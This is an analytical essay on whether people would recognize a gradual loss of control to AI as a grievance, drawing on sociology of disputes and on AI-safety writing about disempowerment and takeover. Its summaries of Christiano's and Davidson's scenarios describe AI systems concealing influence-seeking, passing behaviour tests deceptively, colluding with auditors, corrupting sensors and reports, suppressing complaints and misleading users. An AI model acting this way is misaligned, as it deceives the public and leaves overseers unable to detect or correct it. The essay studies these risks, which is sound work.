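# Whether the public would recognize a loss of control to AI as a grievance

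## What turns a loss of control into a grievance

Loss of control to AI is a state in which people can no longer steer or correct the AI systems, or the AI-run institutions, that shape their lives. Researchers in AI safety have mostly studied how such a state might come about and how engineers or governments might prevent it. Whether the people living in it would know, and mind, is a question for sociology and political psychology. They would have a grievance if they noticed the loss of control, judged it wrong and held someone or something responsible for it. They might form no grievance at all, they might notice the loss of control and object to it, or they might object loudly but blame something else.

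"Control" is ambiguous here. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveys existing definitions and finds that most writers mean control of the AI itself, which is lost when a machine escapes human oversight and nobody can constrain what it does. The paper instead starts from what people want, and defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. Under this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, a country could keep every AI system obedient to its owner and still lose control of its courts if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelmed them.

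Chin and colleagues accept that, under their broad definition, loss of control has long been possible and requires nothing like a superintelligent machine. The definition therefore also covers many ordinary frustrations. To deal with this problem, they insist on always specifying who has lost control and at what level. A driver who follows a navigation app down the wrong road has lost control of little more than the route. The losses that matter for a public grievance are larger and occur in the institutions that set wages, grant credit, inform voters and make law.

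### Sudden or gradual, relative or absolute

In a sudden takeover, AI systems quickly outmanoeuvre human institutions, perhaps after a period of deception. For example, engineers at an electricity company might arrive one morning to find that the software running the grid has locked them out. By lunchtime, everyone would know roughly what had gone wrong.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any coordinated grab for power. For example, a bank might buy software to rank loan applications. At first the loan officers check the ranking. Later they sign it without checking, and eventually the bank stops replacing officers who retire. After ten years nobody at the bank can explain or reverse a refusal, but the bank did not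 lose control of its lending on any particular day.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two outcomes by how people fare materially. In one, relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks. Pay for labor has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. In this scenario that share drifts toward zero, and people live on dividends, government transfers or a basic income. A family might see its income double, but its members could not usefully strike, because nobody needs their work, and a boycott would have little effect, because household spending has become a small part of demand.

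Absolute disempowerment means that people lose so much influence that they struggle to meet basic needs. For example, a few years later the same family could be unable to heat its flat because data centers outbid households for electricity. Measured economic growth might be high in both cases.

One outcome may also lead to the other. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before automation is complete. The model is an illustration, not a forecast. But if events did happen in that order, people would have the least to complain about while they still had leverage.

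### Naming, blaming, claiming

The standard account of how an injury becomes a complaint comes from the sociology of law. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) observed that researchers in their field studied courts and lawsuits but neglected the many more injuries that never reach court. They divided the path from injury to dispute into three steps.

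Naming happens when a person tells herself that an experience has injured her. For years, shipyard workers assumed that anyone who had installed insulation for a decade would have trouble breathing. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when they came to see their condition as a problem. Blaming follows when the worker holds his employer or the maker of the insulation at fault. Fault implies that someone broke a norm and that something could be done about it, so complaining about the weather or inflation is not a grievance in this sense, and neither is wishing to be better looking. Claiming happens when he takes the grievance to the party he holds responsible and asks for a remedy. If that party refuses, or stalls for long enough, they have a dispute.

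Harms drop out at every step, and Felstiner and colleagues report that most drop out early. Naming fails when victims lack information, when those responsible for the harm manipulate that information, or when everyone nearby has the same trouble and calls it normal. Blaming often fails because people blame themselves, as when the applicant whom the bank's software turned down concludes that she should have saved more. Claiming fails when people complain to their families but never to the bank, or when a lawyer persuades them that the sum is too small to pursue.

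An early remedy can also lead people to give up a claim to control. Felstiner and colleagues suggest that workers' compensation, early in the twentieth century, may have helped persuade American workers to trust their employers with safety and drop their claims to control the workplace. The case is relevant to hopes that a basic income will settle the politics of automation, because the workers got money but not control over the shop floor.

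The scheme is difficult to apply to AI. Felstiner and colleagues count an experience as injurious if the person who undergoes it disvalues it. Almost everyone would agree that asbestosis qualifies, but a loss of influence may not, because some people never much wanted the influence. If a man does not mind that software now makes the decisions his town council used to make, it is unclear whether he has suffered an injury he fails to perceive or no injury at all. Felstiner and colleagues concede that a researcher has to choose someone's definition of harm. Silence is therefore ambiguous evidence, since it could come from people who cannot see what they have lost or from people who can see it and are content.

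### An injustice with an author

Hardship produces resignation or cynicism at least as readily as anger. According to *Talking Politics* (Gamson, 1992), a study of how working people discuss public affairs, the difference depends on an "injustice frame", which is moral indignation at motivated human actors who bear some of the responsibility for the suffering. Gamson's later chapter, *Constructing Social Protest* (1995), gives the example of rain on a parade, which may seem dreadfully unfair but leaves people with nobody to be angry at. The actors can be companies or government agencies as well as individuals. They need not be malicious, since greed or indifference is enough, and they may be acting under constraint.

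This makes it harder to turn gradual disempowerment into a grievance. The bank bought its software because rival banks had bought theirs, and the rivals would give the same explanation. In that account no one is responsible, and Gamson predicts that people who hear it will make the best of things. But someone chose to make each purchase, and a campaigner could name the board that approved it.

People may blame the wrong party, however. Gamson holds that the target must be concrete, even if it is mistaken. He found that media discussion of the declining American steel industry tended to blame Japanese competitors and the consumer advocates who had pressed for costly safety rules, rather than the steel companies' own decisions to stop investing in their mills. He sees no easy solution, because an accurate account of large social forces fails to stir people, while a vivid villain may draw their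 anger away from the forces that did the damage.

*What Strikes the Responsive Chord?* (Ketelaars, 2016) compared the leaflets for 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain with the reasons that about 5,500 participants gave for coming. When organizers blamed a specific person, party or organization, 35% of participants repeated the charge, compared with 22% for a general actor such as "the banks" and 13% for an abstract cause such as "the economic system". Participants also repeated complaints that touched daily life more often than remote or technical ones, at 13% against 7%. Fewer than a third of those who received the questionnaire returned it, and all of them had already turned out, at demonstrations large enough to attract researchers, so the study cannot show whether abstract blame keeps people at home. But even these committed participants were least likely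 to repeat abstract blame, and most of the vocabulary of AI risk is abstract.

### Worries, private complaints and shared ones

A grievance concerns something that has happened or is happening. A woman who tells a pollster that AI might one day run the country is worried about something that may happen. She has reported no injury and has nobody yet to blame for one. Worry can move people to act, as it did opponents of nuclear power, but indignation may be harder to raise about the future. Gamson found injustice frames prominent in media discussion of affirmative action and barely visible in discussion of nuclear power. The focus on future harm may be part of the reason, but it cannot be all of it, because he found just as few injustice frames in discussion of the Arab–Israeli conflict, where both sides have many past injuries. Widespread concern about AI in a poll therefore does not by itself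 show a grievance. Low concern would not prove much either, since people may object to a loss once they feel it, even if they never feared it.

Many people can also hold the same grievance without knowing that they share it. Felstiner and colleagues tell of a woman in Chicago whom police strip-searched during a routine traffic stop. She sued for damages, won, and talked about the case on television. Hundreds of women then called the station with similar stories. The broadcast turned a private shame into a complaint about the police. Felstiner and colleagues add that people are much more likely to respond collectively when a person's confidants also know one another. That may matter more as people take their troubles to AI systems. A chatbot may well respond sympathetically to someone who was refused a loan, but it will not introduce them to others the bank refused.

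People have to recognize a loss of control as a grievance before they can coordinate against it. Once many people do, they still face separate obstacles to organizing, bargaining or striking. The people who call a protest must already see something wrong, but not everyone who joins does. Gamson notes that some people join first and acquire the political convictions by taking part.

### A worked example with invented numbers

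Suppose that AI systems have taken over decisions about lending, hiring and benefits in some town, and that the change affects 1,000 people. All the figures here are made up. Half of the 1,000 notice the change, which makes 500. Of those, 40% judge it to be wrong, which makes 200. Of those, 30% name the right cause:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 60

Suppose a newspaper campaign makes all 1,000 people notice, while the share of them who object stays at 40% and the share of objectors who name the right cause stays at 30%. The result is 1,000 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 120 people, up from 60 when only half noticed. If the campaign instead left awareness at one half but got everyone who objected to name the right cause, the result would be 200. Raising the lowest rate to 100% produces the largest gain, and in this town the lowest rate is the share of objectors who name the right cause.

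Felstiner and colleagues count an injured person as having a grievance if she holds somebody at fault, even if she is mistaken about who it is. By that definition, some of the other 140 people who think the change wrong have a grievance, though against the wrong party. The rest object to the change but blame nobody for it, so they do not have a grievance.

The sum also assumes that the rates do not affect one another, which is doubtful. People who learn of a change only from the newspaper may mind it less than people who noticed it themselves, in which case the campaign would yield fewer than 120. Or the campaign might yield more than 120 if, as with the Chicago broadcast, each person's judgment hardens as she learns of the others.

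### Why nobody has the real numbers

A researcher would want to know how many people have suffered a loss of control before asking how many notice it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short post on an online forum, observes that figures on AI adoption do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. A programmer who lets AI write all her code may be building things she could never have built alone, but she may also have stopped understanding what she ships, and her hours of use could be the same either way.

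The post proposes better signs, such as whether people can predict what a system will do and whether human supervisors merely rubber-stamp its decisions. An auditor can check for rubber-stamping by slipping in a few decisions that the supervisors ought to reject. A reader replied that this check will mostly catch failures the auditor thought of, and will miss institutions where supervisors spot the error but have reasons to keep quiet.

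The post also suggests relying on what people say about themselves, but that is little help here because a person who has not noticed a loss cannot report it. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* makes the same point about surveys of legal disputes, which cannot record the many injuries that go unperceived. Asking can also change what people perceive. Felstiner and colleagues warned that questions about symptoms could change how shipyard workers perceived their own lungs, and a survey about lost control might likewise create the perception it was meant to measure.

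*Who's in Charge?* (2026) avoids the problem by examining behavior. It grades real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for their potential to disempower the user. Asking whether to send a message now counts as mild, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life counts as severe. This is a reasonable way to study personal dependence, but it would miss the bank's customers, who may never have messaged an AI system.

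### What might block recognition

Three conditions could keep many people from recognizing a loss of control as a grievance. First, the change may be so slow that each year looks much like the one before, and people never reach the stage of naming the loss. Second, life may stay comfortable, so that people see who makes the decisions and find nothing wrong with it. Third, AI systems may select or write the news, search results and advice from which people would learn what has changed. Chin and colleagues class AI curation of online content as a failure of sensing, the part of control by which people find out how things stand. Such a failure can hide the loss or lead people to blame the wrong party for it.

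## The case that no grievance would form

People who lost control gradually might keep seeing every sign that they now take as proof of being in charge. Their incomes would rise, they would still vote, and they would get a fluent answer to any question about the state of the world. Kulveit and colleagues supply most of this argument, although they set out to explain why disempowerment would be hard to stop and only briefly discuss how it would look to the people living through it.

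Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions in line: explicitly, through votes, strikes, boycotts and purchases, and implicitly, by being needed. A government that depends on its people for taxes, soldiers and clerks would hurt itself by ruining them, even if it never holds an election. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit pressure may matter more, and they think people find it hard to recognize because nobody has ever seen it absent. AI would then remove a protection that few people know they have. Residents might not notice that their town had stopped needing them, though they would certainly notice if it cancelled its elections.

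### Rising incomes, regular elections, helpful assistants

Economic growth could hide the loss of economic influence. Household spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so households' choices decide most of what the economy produces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over twenty years the economy grows tenfold while household spending only doubles. If the economy starts at 100, households begin by spending 70 and end by spending 140 in an economy of 1,000:

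140 ÷ 1,000 = 14%

In one scenario, every household becomes twice as well off while the share of the economy that responds to households falls by four-fifths. Household spending rises by about 3.5% a year, which would feel like a long run of good years. The rest of the economy increasingly serves AI operations, such as vast computing centers running calculations for purposes that no person chose.

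Growth of this kind would hide the change from people who look at their own bank balance, but statisticians would notice it, because with these numbers the household share drops from 70% to under 65% in the first year after decades of barely moving. Most people would also stop working for a living. They would almost certainly notice that, but they might see it as a misfortune or as early retirement rather than as a loss of influence.

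Elections could continue while deciding less. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is. Crime might fall and public services improve. A citizen who objected to a decision would find the reasoning too complex to criticize, and an oversight board might need another AI system to review the decision. The candidates and campaigns would be real, and the winners would take office, but voters and politicians would no longer control the important choices.

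This part of the argument has a weakness, because elections prompt people to compare promises with results. If a party wins and nothing changes, its supporters have a reason to be angry, and they get another every few years. They may well blame the party.

The remaining step concerns how people learn about any of this. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI intermediaries to curate, interpret and personalize much of what people read and watch, and AI companions to take over roles that colleagues, advisers and therapists now fill. The economist's chart of the falling household share would reach most people through such a system, if it reached them at all. Without lying, an assistant asked about a refused loan could explain the lending criteria accurately and never mention that nobody at the bank can change them. This step is important because it could make up for weaknesses in the other two.

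### What the argument proves about perception

Kulveit and colleagues ask, "Wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" and answer, "Not necessarily." But their explanation is almost entirely about why people might fail to coordinate and stop it, which could happen even if they saw the problem clearly. Companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which will bring them more wealth. States that depend on taxes from AI profits will have less reason to represent their citizens. AI may also give those states more influence over culture, which would make it harder for citizens to organize.

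Kulveit and colleagues discuss perception in scattered passages, none of which includes observations of what people notice. They suggest that prosperity might mask the shift and that government might become too complex to criticize. They conclude by warning of harms that people cannot easily recognize in advance, but a harm that nobody foresaw can be obvious once it arrives. They add that researchers lack an external reference point for measuring how well a whole society serves its members. They propose several measures, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the complexity of legislation, which would put the change on record if officials published them.

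One comparison likens humanity's possible future to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and media now flourish while their nations remain marginal within modern states. It shows that a culture can flourish while its people lack influence. But it is also partial evidence that people would recognize such a loss, since Indigenous nations have pressed claims over land and treaties for generations. Settlers and governments took that land openly, however, so the case is weak evidence about how people would respond to a loss with no conqueror.

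The other illustration is a society's learned wariness of new dangers, which Kulveit and colleagues call cultural antibodies. People took a long time to become wary of spam, online radicalization and addictive video games, and AI may produce subtler dangers faster than people can learn about them. This is a reason to expect people to recognize the dangers late. It also depends on change being too fast to understand, while the argument from growth requires it to be too smooth to feel. Both could be true of different parts of life, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

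Kulveit and colleagues show that rising incomes, regular elections and good services are all compatible with a severe loss of influence, so anyone who relies on those signals could be misled. The paper leaves open the empirical question of whether people do rely on them.

### When the numbers stay good

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains why the signals themselves might become unreliable. He observes that machine learning is best at goals that someone can measure quickly. Reported crime is easier to measure than crime prevented, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. As AI systems get better at pursuing the measurable goal, the gap between that goal and the real one widens.

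Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints and to raise the share of residents who say they feel safe. At first the system helps officers catch more burglars, and both numbers improve. Later it finds easier ways to improve them, such as hiding failures and discouraging people from complaining. Similarly, Christiano expects legislation to become very good at seeming to help constituents and eventually to weaken their ability to perceive problems. For a while officials would spot each distortion and choose a better measure. In time, correcting the measures would also become too complex for them, and they would hand that task to systems that pursue some measure of their own.

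The police example is relevant because complaints make grievances visible. A system trained to reduce complaints will tend to prevent them whether or not it removes their causes. The public could then appear contented in every official figure despite having plenty to complain about.

Christiano thinks people may never reach a consensus that things have gone wrong. But he also writes that many people already have a vague sense that something is amiss, and he expects poorly aimed populist pushes for reform. In his scenario, intellectual elites are the most uncertain, and they can argue in good faith about whether AI systems pursue worse purposes than shareholders and corrupt officials did. His essay therefore gives more support to the claim that people would be confused about the cause than to the claim that they would have no grievance.

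The period of confusion may also be short. Replying to readers of the essay, Christiano said that this phase might seem quite brief to an onlooker, because AI would soon make events move much faster. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that such a halfway state could last. He argued that people with reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to undo the manipulation, and that people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything. If Shulman is right, nobody would live for decades in a comfortable society that had quietly slipped out of human control, so people would have little time to get used to it.

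Christiano's later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) develops the point about indicators. AI systems run factories, investments and defense so well that people can no longer evaluate the plans and have to judge by results alone. In embarrassing early failures, a financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the messages that would have reported its fall.

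People fix each of these problems. They penalize the systems for fraud discovered later, audit the auditors and install hundreds of cameras. The fixes work, and people become healthier, better educated and happier by every measure they have. But machines build and maintain the new cameras too, and the whole apparatus now exists to keep anyone from ever reporting trouble. Eventually, machines seize or corrupt the sensors, and the reports stay perfect while people die or lose all power.

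The people in this story know that they do not understand their world. Many find it frightening, and some complain to the end. Their objections fade because they cannot point to any harm while homes and products keep improving, and because they can no longer tell a real warning from a bogus one. Watchdog systems can always produce an alarming story and auditors a reassuring one, and the public grows numb to both. In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, these people have noticed a change but cannot complete the naming step, because they cannot show, even to themselves, that it has injured them.

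Christiano heavily caveats his story, in which alignment is harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently than he expects, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He also thinks messier stories are likely, in which AI systems commit fraud and theft early and people spend their time yelling at one another. People in those stories would have many grievances. The quiet version depends on officials being good at fixing visible failures, because each failure they prevent is a scandal that could have alerted people.

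### The boiling frog

People might also fail to notice a slow loss of control because it arrives as many separate problems. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, smaller disruptions build up and interact, eroding society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She calls this a boiling-frog scenario, after the frog that supposedly stays in a pot because the water heats slowly.

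Kasirzadeh's worked example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. She argues that these troubles make one another worse. Government surveillance provokes resistance, for example, and the resistance provokes more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

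People in Kasirzadeh's scenario would have plenty to complain about. They resist surveillance, and nobody could overlook the loss of two in five jobs. They at first take the break-ins for isolated incidents, but eventually see a pattern. The combined fragility of the whole system is what grows slowly. The scenario therefore gives a good reason to think that people might notice the separate harms but miss their combined effect, and a much weaker reason to think that they would have no grievances. Kasirzadeh's paper also explains how catastrophes are caused and does not claim to measure what the public perceives.

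Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, makes the bolder claim that disempowerment would be invisible because it would be gradual. The paper argues that AI-run information systems favor urgent, emotional issues, so institutions devote their money and experts to the latest crisis and lose the capacity to think about slow changes. In its simulation, human institutional capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. Those figures follow from the model's assumptions, and the simulation does not test whether the disempowerment would be invisible. In Sahoo's account, the public is angry about other things, and that anger leaves no attention for the loss of control.

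### Drift and concealment

Most of this argument describes drift, in which nobody intends to hide anything. In Kulveit and colleagues' examples, companies lobby against regulation to protect their profits, states compete for advantage, and people who love their AI companions try to reduce the stigma.

Christiano considers a different case in the second part of *What failure looks like*, in which AI systems have come to seek influence for its own sake. Early on, such systems would gain influence by being useful and looking as innocuous as possible. Tests for good behavior might make things worse, because a system that seeks influence and understands the test will pass it. Society could then seem to be drifting while these systems were actively concealing themselves.

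The police system that suppresses complaints falls between the two. Nobody told it to hide anything, and it need not have any aim beyond the number it was trained to improve, yet residents are deceived. Companies that use their wealth to sway public opinion add ordinary human persuasion. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which influenced policy and culture for decades.

If control is lost through drift, anyone who looks can still find the facts. A journalist could ask the bank how many refusals a person reversed last year and get an honest answer of none. If the loss is concealed, the answer might be false, and she would need a way to check it that did not rely on the systems she was investigating.

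Concealment is better than drift at preventing people from noticing, but if they discovered the deception, they would have the culprit that Gamson's injustice frame requires, and a scandal could follow. Drift leaves more in the open but gives people nobody to blame. A theorist who expects no grievance to form therefore cannot simply combine the advantages of both.

### Power that shapes what people want

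Political theorists studied why populations stay silent long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power. The first is the most visible, as when a landlord outvotes his tenants at a public meeting, and political scientists can study it by recording who wins. The landlord uses the second when he keeps rents off the agenda, so that the tenants have a grievance but no chance to press it. In the third, which Lukes added, the powerful shape what others believe and want, so tenants may come to see the rent as part of the natural order and form no grievance.

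In the argument from AI, growth and complexity might explain why people fail to see a loss, but not why they might see it and not mind. The third dimension would explain that. An AI system that advises people throughout their lives could influence what they expect from a government or a job, and so what they would count as an injury.

Lukes proposed distinguishing real contentment from a grievance that was kept from forming by asking what people would want if they could judge freely. He drew on Matthew Crenson's study of neighboring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, while Gary, which U.S. Steel dominated, waited until 1962, even though the company did little open lobbying. Lukes could safely assume that Gary's residents would rather not be poisoned, but it is less safe to assume that people would want influence.

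Lukes also held that power requires agents who could have acted otherwise and can therefore be held responsible. That fits a company that spends money to make its customers content with less influence, but it fits drift poorly. In drift, there may be nobody deliberately shaping what people want, and a theory about the effects of power doesn't automatically apply when nobody exercises it.

### A quiet valley in Appalachia

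The main empirical case for the third dimension is John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of the Clear Fork Valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A British-owned company acquired most of the valley's land in the late nineteenth century and still held it in the 1970s. The residents were poor even though the land was rich in coal. The company paid little property tax, so the county had little to spend on schools and roads. Gaventa wanted to know why such plain inequality produced so little open protest.

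He found the same quiet in the United Mine Workers. Its president, Tony Boyle, ran a corrupt administration. Joseph Yablonski challenged him as a reformer in 1969, lost the election, and was murdered weeks later. Miners in the district that included the valley supported Boyle in that election and again in 1972, when the union as a whole voted him out.

Gaventa looked for indirect evidence of a suppressed grievance and traced how the silence had come about. When the company arrived, it brought jobs and talked about progress in a way that treated the mountain people's ways as backward. In the early 1930s miners in the area rebelled, and the coal operators and local authorities defeated them with violence and evictions. Gaventa argued that repeated defeat led people to stop trying and then, gradually, to stop thinking that anyone could change their situation.

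Gaventa then looked at moments when the balance of power shifted. In the early 1970s, with some outside support, residents formed community organizations and began to challenge strip mining and the company's low taxes. He reasoned that a little more power would not have produced complaints if residents had been content, so he took the complaints as a sign that their earlier silence had not been consent.

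The inference is reasonable, but it does not rule out at least two other explanations. The organizers, among whom Gaventa had worked, may have created a grievance where there had been none. Many residents also kept quiet because they were afraid of losing a job or a company-owned house, a fear Gaventa recorded. James Scott, in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), argued that the weak often defer in public out of prudence and complain bitterly when the powerful cannot hear them. To the extent that fear explains the silence in the valley, its residents had a grievance and hid it.

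The valley also differs from the AI scenarios in important ways. Its residents were poor, a known company owned the land, and force had played a large part in their defeat. Under relative disempowerment, people would be comfortable and would lose control through many small decisions, with little or no force. Gaventa shows that people can go for decades without openly challenging a serious loss of control, but his case does not show that comfortable people would do so, or that silence can last among people who have not learned it from an earlier defeat.

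Gaventa's method may be more useful for studying AI than his findings. A researcher could compare two similar towns, one of which had handed its benefits decisions to software, and then see what that town's residents said if they regained a real chance to overrule the software. If they used that chance to raise old complaints, their earlier silence would look like the silence in Gaventa's valley. If they ignored it, contentment would be the simpler explanation, although long habit could produce the same result.

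### What would have to be true

The prediction that no grievance would form is strong, because a few people who object can alert many others. It needs people either to miss the change or to accept it, and it needs the exceptions to stay isolated. It rests on these premises:

1. People judge whether they have a say by signals that would stay good, such as income and working services. Evidence against this would be people who report a loss of influence while their incomes and services are improving.

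2. Each step is small enough for people to adjust to it, and they forget how things stood before. If people keep comparing the present with a much earlier time, or suddenly react once small changes have added up, this premise fails.

3. Comfortable people who do see that AI systems make the decisions do not mind. Experiments could count against this by showing that people object to losing their say even when the machine's decisions are good and they gain from them.

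4. The AI systems that supply news and advice leave the change out or make it seem normal, and people have few other sources. Systems that describe the loss accurately when asked would weaken this premise, and so would a public that distrusts what AI tells it and checks elsewhere.

5. Visible failures are rare, or each passes as an isolated mistake. The premise would be in trouble if accidents and wrongful decisions by automated systems regularly led the public to ask who was in control.

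6. People who lose out early, such as dismissed loan officers or applicants refused without explanation, fail to persuade anyone else. A single case that turned thousands of private complaints into a public one would show how easily this can go wrong.

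## The case that people would notice and object

The public could fail to form a grievance only if society were transformed without ever seriously discussing the change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible on political, economic and psychological grounds. He accepts that AI might gradually weaken human influence, but thinks people would interpret the change, argue about it and fight over it, and that their reactions would alter its course.

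Jedlička's main complaint is that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. model only positive feedback, which strengthens a change, as when AI companies spend their profits on political influence and so make more profits. In his view, they leave out negative feedback, which slows a change, as when people who lose their jobs elect a government that restricts automation. As a result, he argues, the societies they describe move toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own momentum and society adjusts.

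The charge is partly fair. People in Kasirzadeh's scenario do resist surveillance, but this only makes things worse. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt only briefly and, on Jedlička's reading, assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Jedlička is right that neither paper explains why opposition would always fail or backfire. But a government only needs to contain a revolt if people are already angry, so this part of the argument is about whether they could win, and it gives no reason to doubt that they would have a grievance.

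### Interpretation and mobilization

Jedlička starts from an old idea in sociology, that people respond to a situation as they understand it. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its accounts were sound. People will likewise respond to what they think AI is doing. The idea is a reason to expect strong reactions but not accurate ones, since a town might rebel against a loss of control that had barely begun or ignore one that was nearly complete.

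Interpretations matter more once organizations adopt them. Jedlička cites Marx, whose account of industrial society gave workers' movements an explanation for their troubles and a case for acting on them. Marx's opponents organized too. Jedlička imagines a conflict over AI between "AI loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, and a resistance movement of people who have lost work or autonomy. The loyalists would presumably deny that anyone had been harmed. Their denials might persuade some people, but a public dispute about who controls society would make the question hard to overlook.

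Jedlička also cites historical cases. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The printing press helped Reformation writers reach a mass audience and challenge the authority of the Church. He sees early signs of similar resistance today in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to corrupt training data, and the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. He adds that AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier displaced workers.

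The machine-breakers, however, had lost wages and could see both the machine and its owner. Their riots show that people object to losing a livelihood, which absolute disempowerment would eventually threaten, but are weaker evidence about how a family would react if its income doubled while its influence disappeared. The historical record is also biased toward resistance, because riots leave court records and songs, while people who quietly accept a new machine leave little for historians to find. Jedlička offers the cases as illustrations of recurring patterns and does not claim that AI will repeat them.

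He himself proposes that a "social singularity" could come before any technological one. He means a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect very powerful AI, whether or not it ever arrives. People might then act against a loss of control before it happened. Expecting a loss of control is only a worry, not yet a grievance, but layoffs and surveillance would give people present harms to connect it to.

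Jedlička also concedes that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest erupted, seemingly out of nowhere. This makes his view hard to test, because twenty quiet years would be consistent both with it and with the view that people would feel no grievance.

### The urge to restore a lost freedom

Jedlička's psychological reason for expecting resistance is reactance, a concept from Jack Brehm's *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). When people believe they are free to do something and then see that freedom threatened or removed, they want it back. The forbidden option becomes more attractive, and they may defy or resent whoever interfered.

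In one experiment, Brehm and his colleagues asked students to rate several records. They told some students that they could choose one to keep, and others that the experimenter would pick one for them. At the next session, they told each student that the record he or she had ranked third was unavailable. Students who had expected to choose tended to rate the missing record more highly than before, while those who had expected the experimenter to pick did not.

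That comparison matters for AI because people feel reactance only if they believe they had the freedom they are losing. A shopkeeper who used to argue his case with a loan officer every spring will probably resent software that refuses to hear it. A customer who never thought she could argue with a bank has lost the same opportunity but may feel nothing. People must also see a threat, so an order from a benefits office is likely to provoke more reactance than a suggestion from an assistant, even if nearly everyone follows the suggestion. Jedlička expects resistance where AI systems seem to prescribe behavior or watch people closely, but he thinks others will become attached to the same systems and defend them.

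Reactance may also fade when people think a restriction is final. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons told some participants that a lower speed limit in cities would definitely come into force, and told others that it might still fail. Compared with people who heard nothing about its chances, the first group viewed the limit more favorably and the second group less favorably. A speed limit is a minor restriction, and participants judged it from a written description. But the result suggests that people may object most while they think a change could still be stopped, and that describing AI as inevitable may make people view it more favorably.

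Camille Wortman and Brehm proposed in 1975 that people who expect to have control first fight to regain it and, after enough failures, become helpless. This resembles what Gaventa thought had happened in the Clear Fork Valley. If reactance is the mechanism, people should object early, and a researcher who arrived late might find only resignation.

### Years to look, and reasons to

A slow change also gives people time to study it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson's rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, contrasts a gradual loss of control with a coup or a sudden AI takeover. In a coup, it might be too late to respond by the time people understood what was happening, and the leaders would be fighting hard to finish it. In a gradual loss of control, researchers could watch the problem develop and respond to what they learned. They could also use powerful AI to help,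 provided it was not sabotaging their work.

In his second argument, Davidson doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power without realizing it. They have a great deal to lose, and if developers have solved alignment, so that AI systems do what people intend, these leaders can also consult truthful AI advisers far more intelligent than any human. "They'll be informed about their upcoming disempowerment", he writes, and he thinks they could agree to prevent it because there are few of them.

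This is a good argument against the idea that everyone would lose control without noticing, but it is less reassuring about the public. Davidson agrees that states may stop serving citizens whose work they no longer need, and he thinks power is much more likely to concentrate in a small group than aligned AI is to leave every human powerless. The public could therefore lose most of its influence before any president felt threatened, and a president whose adviser described this accurately might welcome it.

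Davidson gives one reason to think that ordinary people would notice some harms. People whom AI exploited, for example by keeping them hooked on entertainment, would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. This depends on neighbors faring differently, so it would help less with a loss that everyone in town shared, such as a court that no human could overrule.

### A public that prefers not to know

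Davidson then argues against himself by imagining a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt AI systems for particular customers. The AI systems do not seek power, but they divert more and more resources to activities that people would, on reflection, consider worthless. People still use them because anyone who refuses falls behind.

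People in this world adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. They decide that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips may be putting resources to good use. Some embrace successionism, the view that AI should inherit the future from humanity, and others claim not to care what happens in 20 years. Most no longer want to hear that humanity is losing anything of value, so they choose AI systems that downplay the danger. Companies supply these systems and stop funding research that would make their products look bad.

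A minority still wants truthful AI, and some companies provide it for a time. But the majority denies that these systems are more truthful and treats the minority's warnings as attacks on its own status. It ignores rigorous studies showing that the systems it uses give a distorted picture. Those systems are increasingly accurate about anything a user can check, and they mislead people mainly about the future, where nobody can easily prove them wrong.

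Most people in this story never complete the naming step. Davidson says that people who want to see what is happening can see it, but others deny that it is happening or that it is bad. The minority has noticed the change, judges it wrong and knows which companies and governments to blame. So even the case against Davidson ends with a bitter quarrel between people who have a grievance and the rest, who refuse to accept it.

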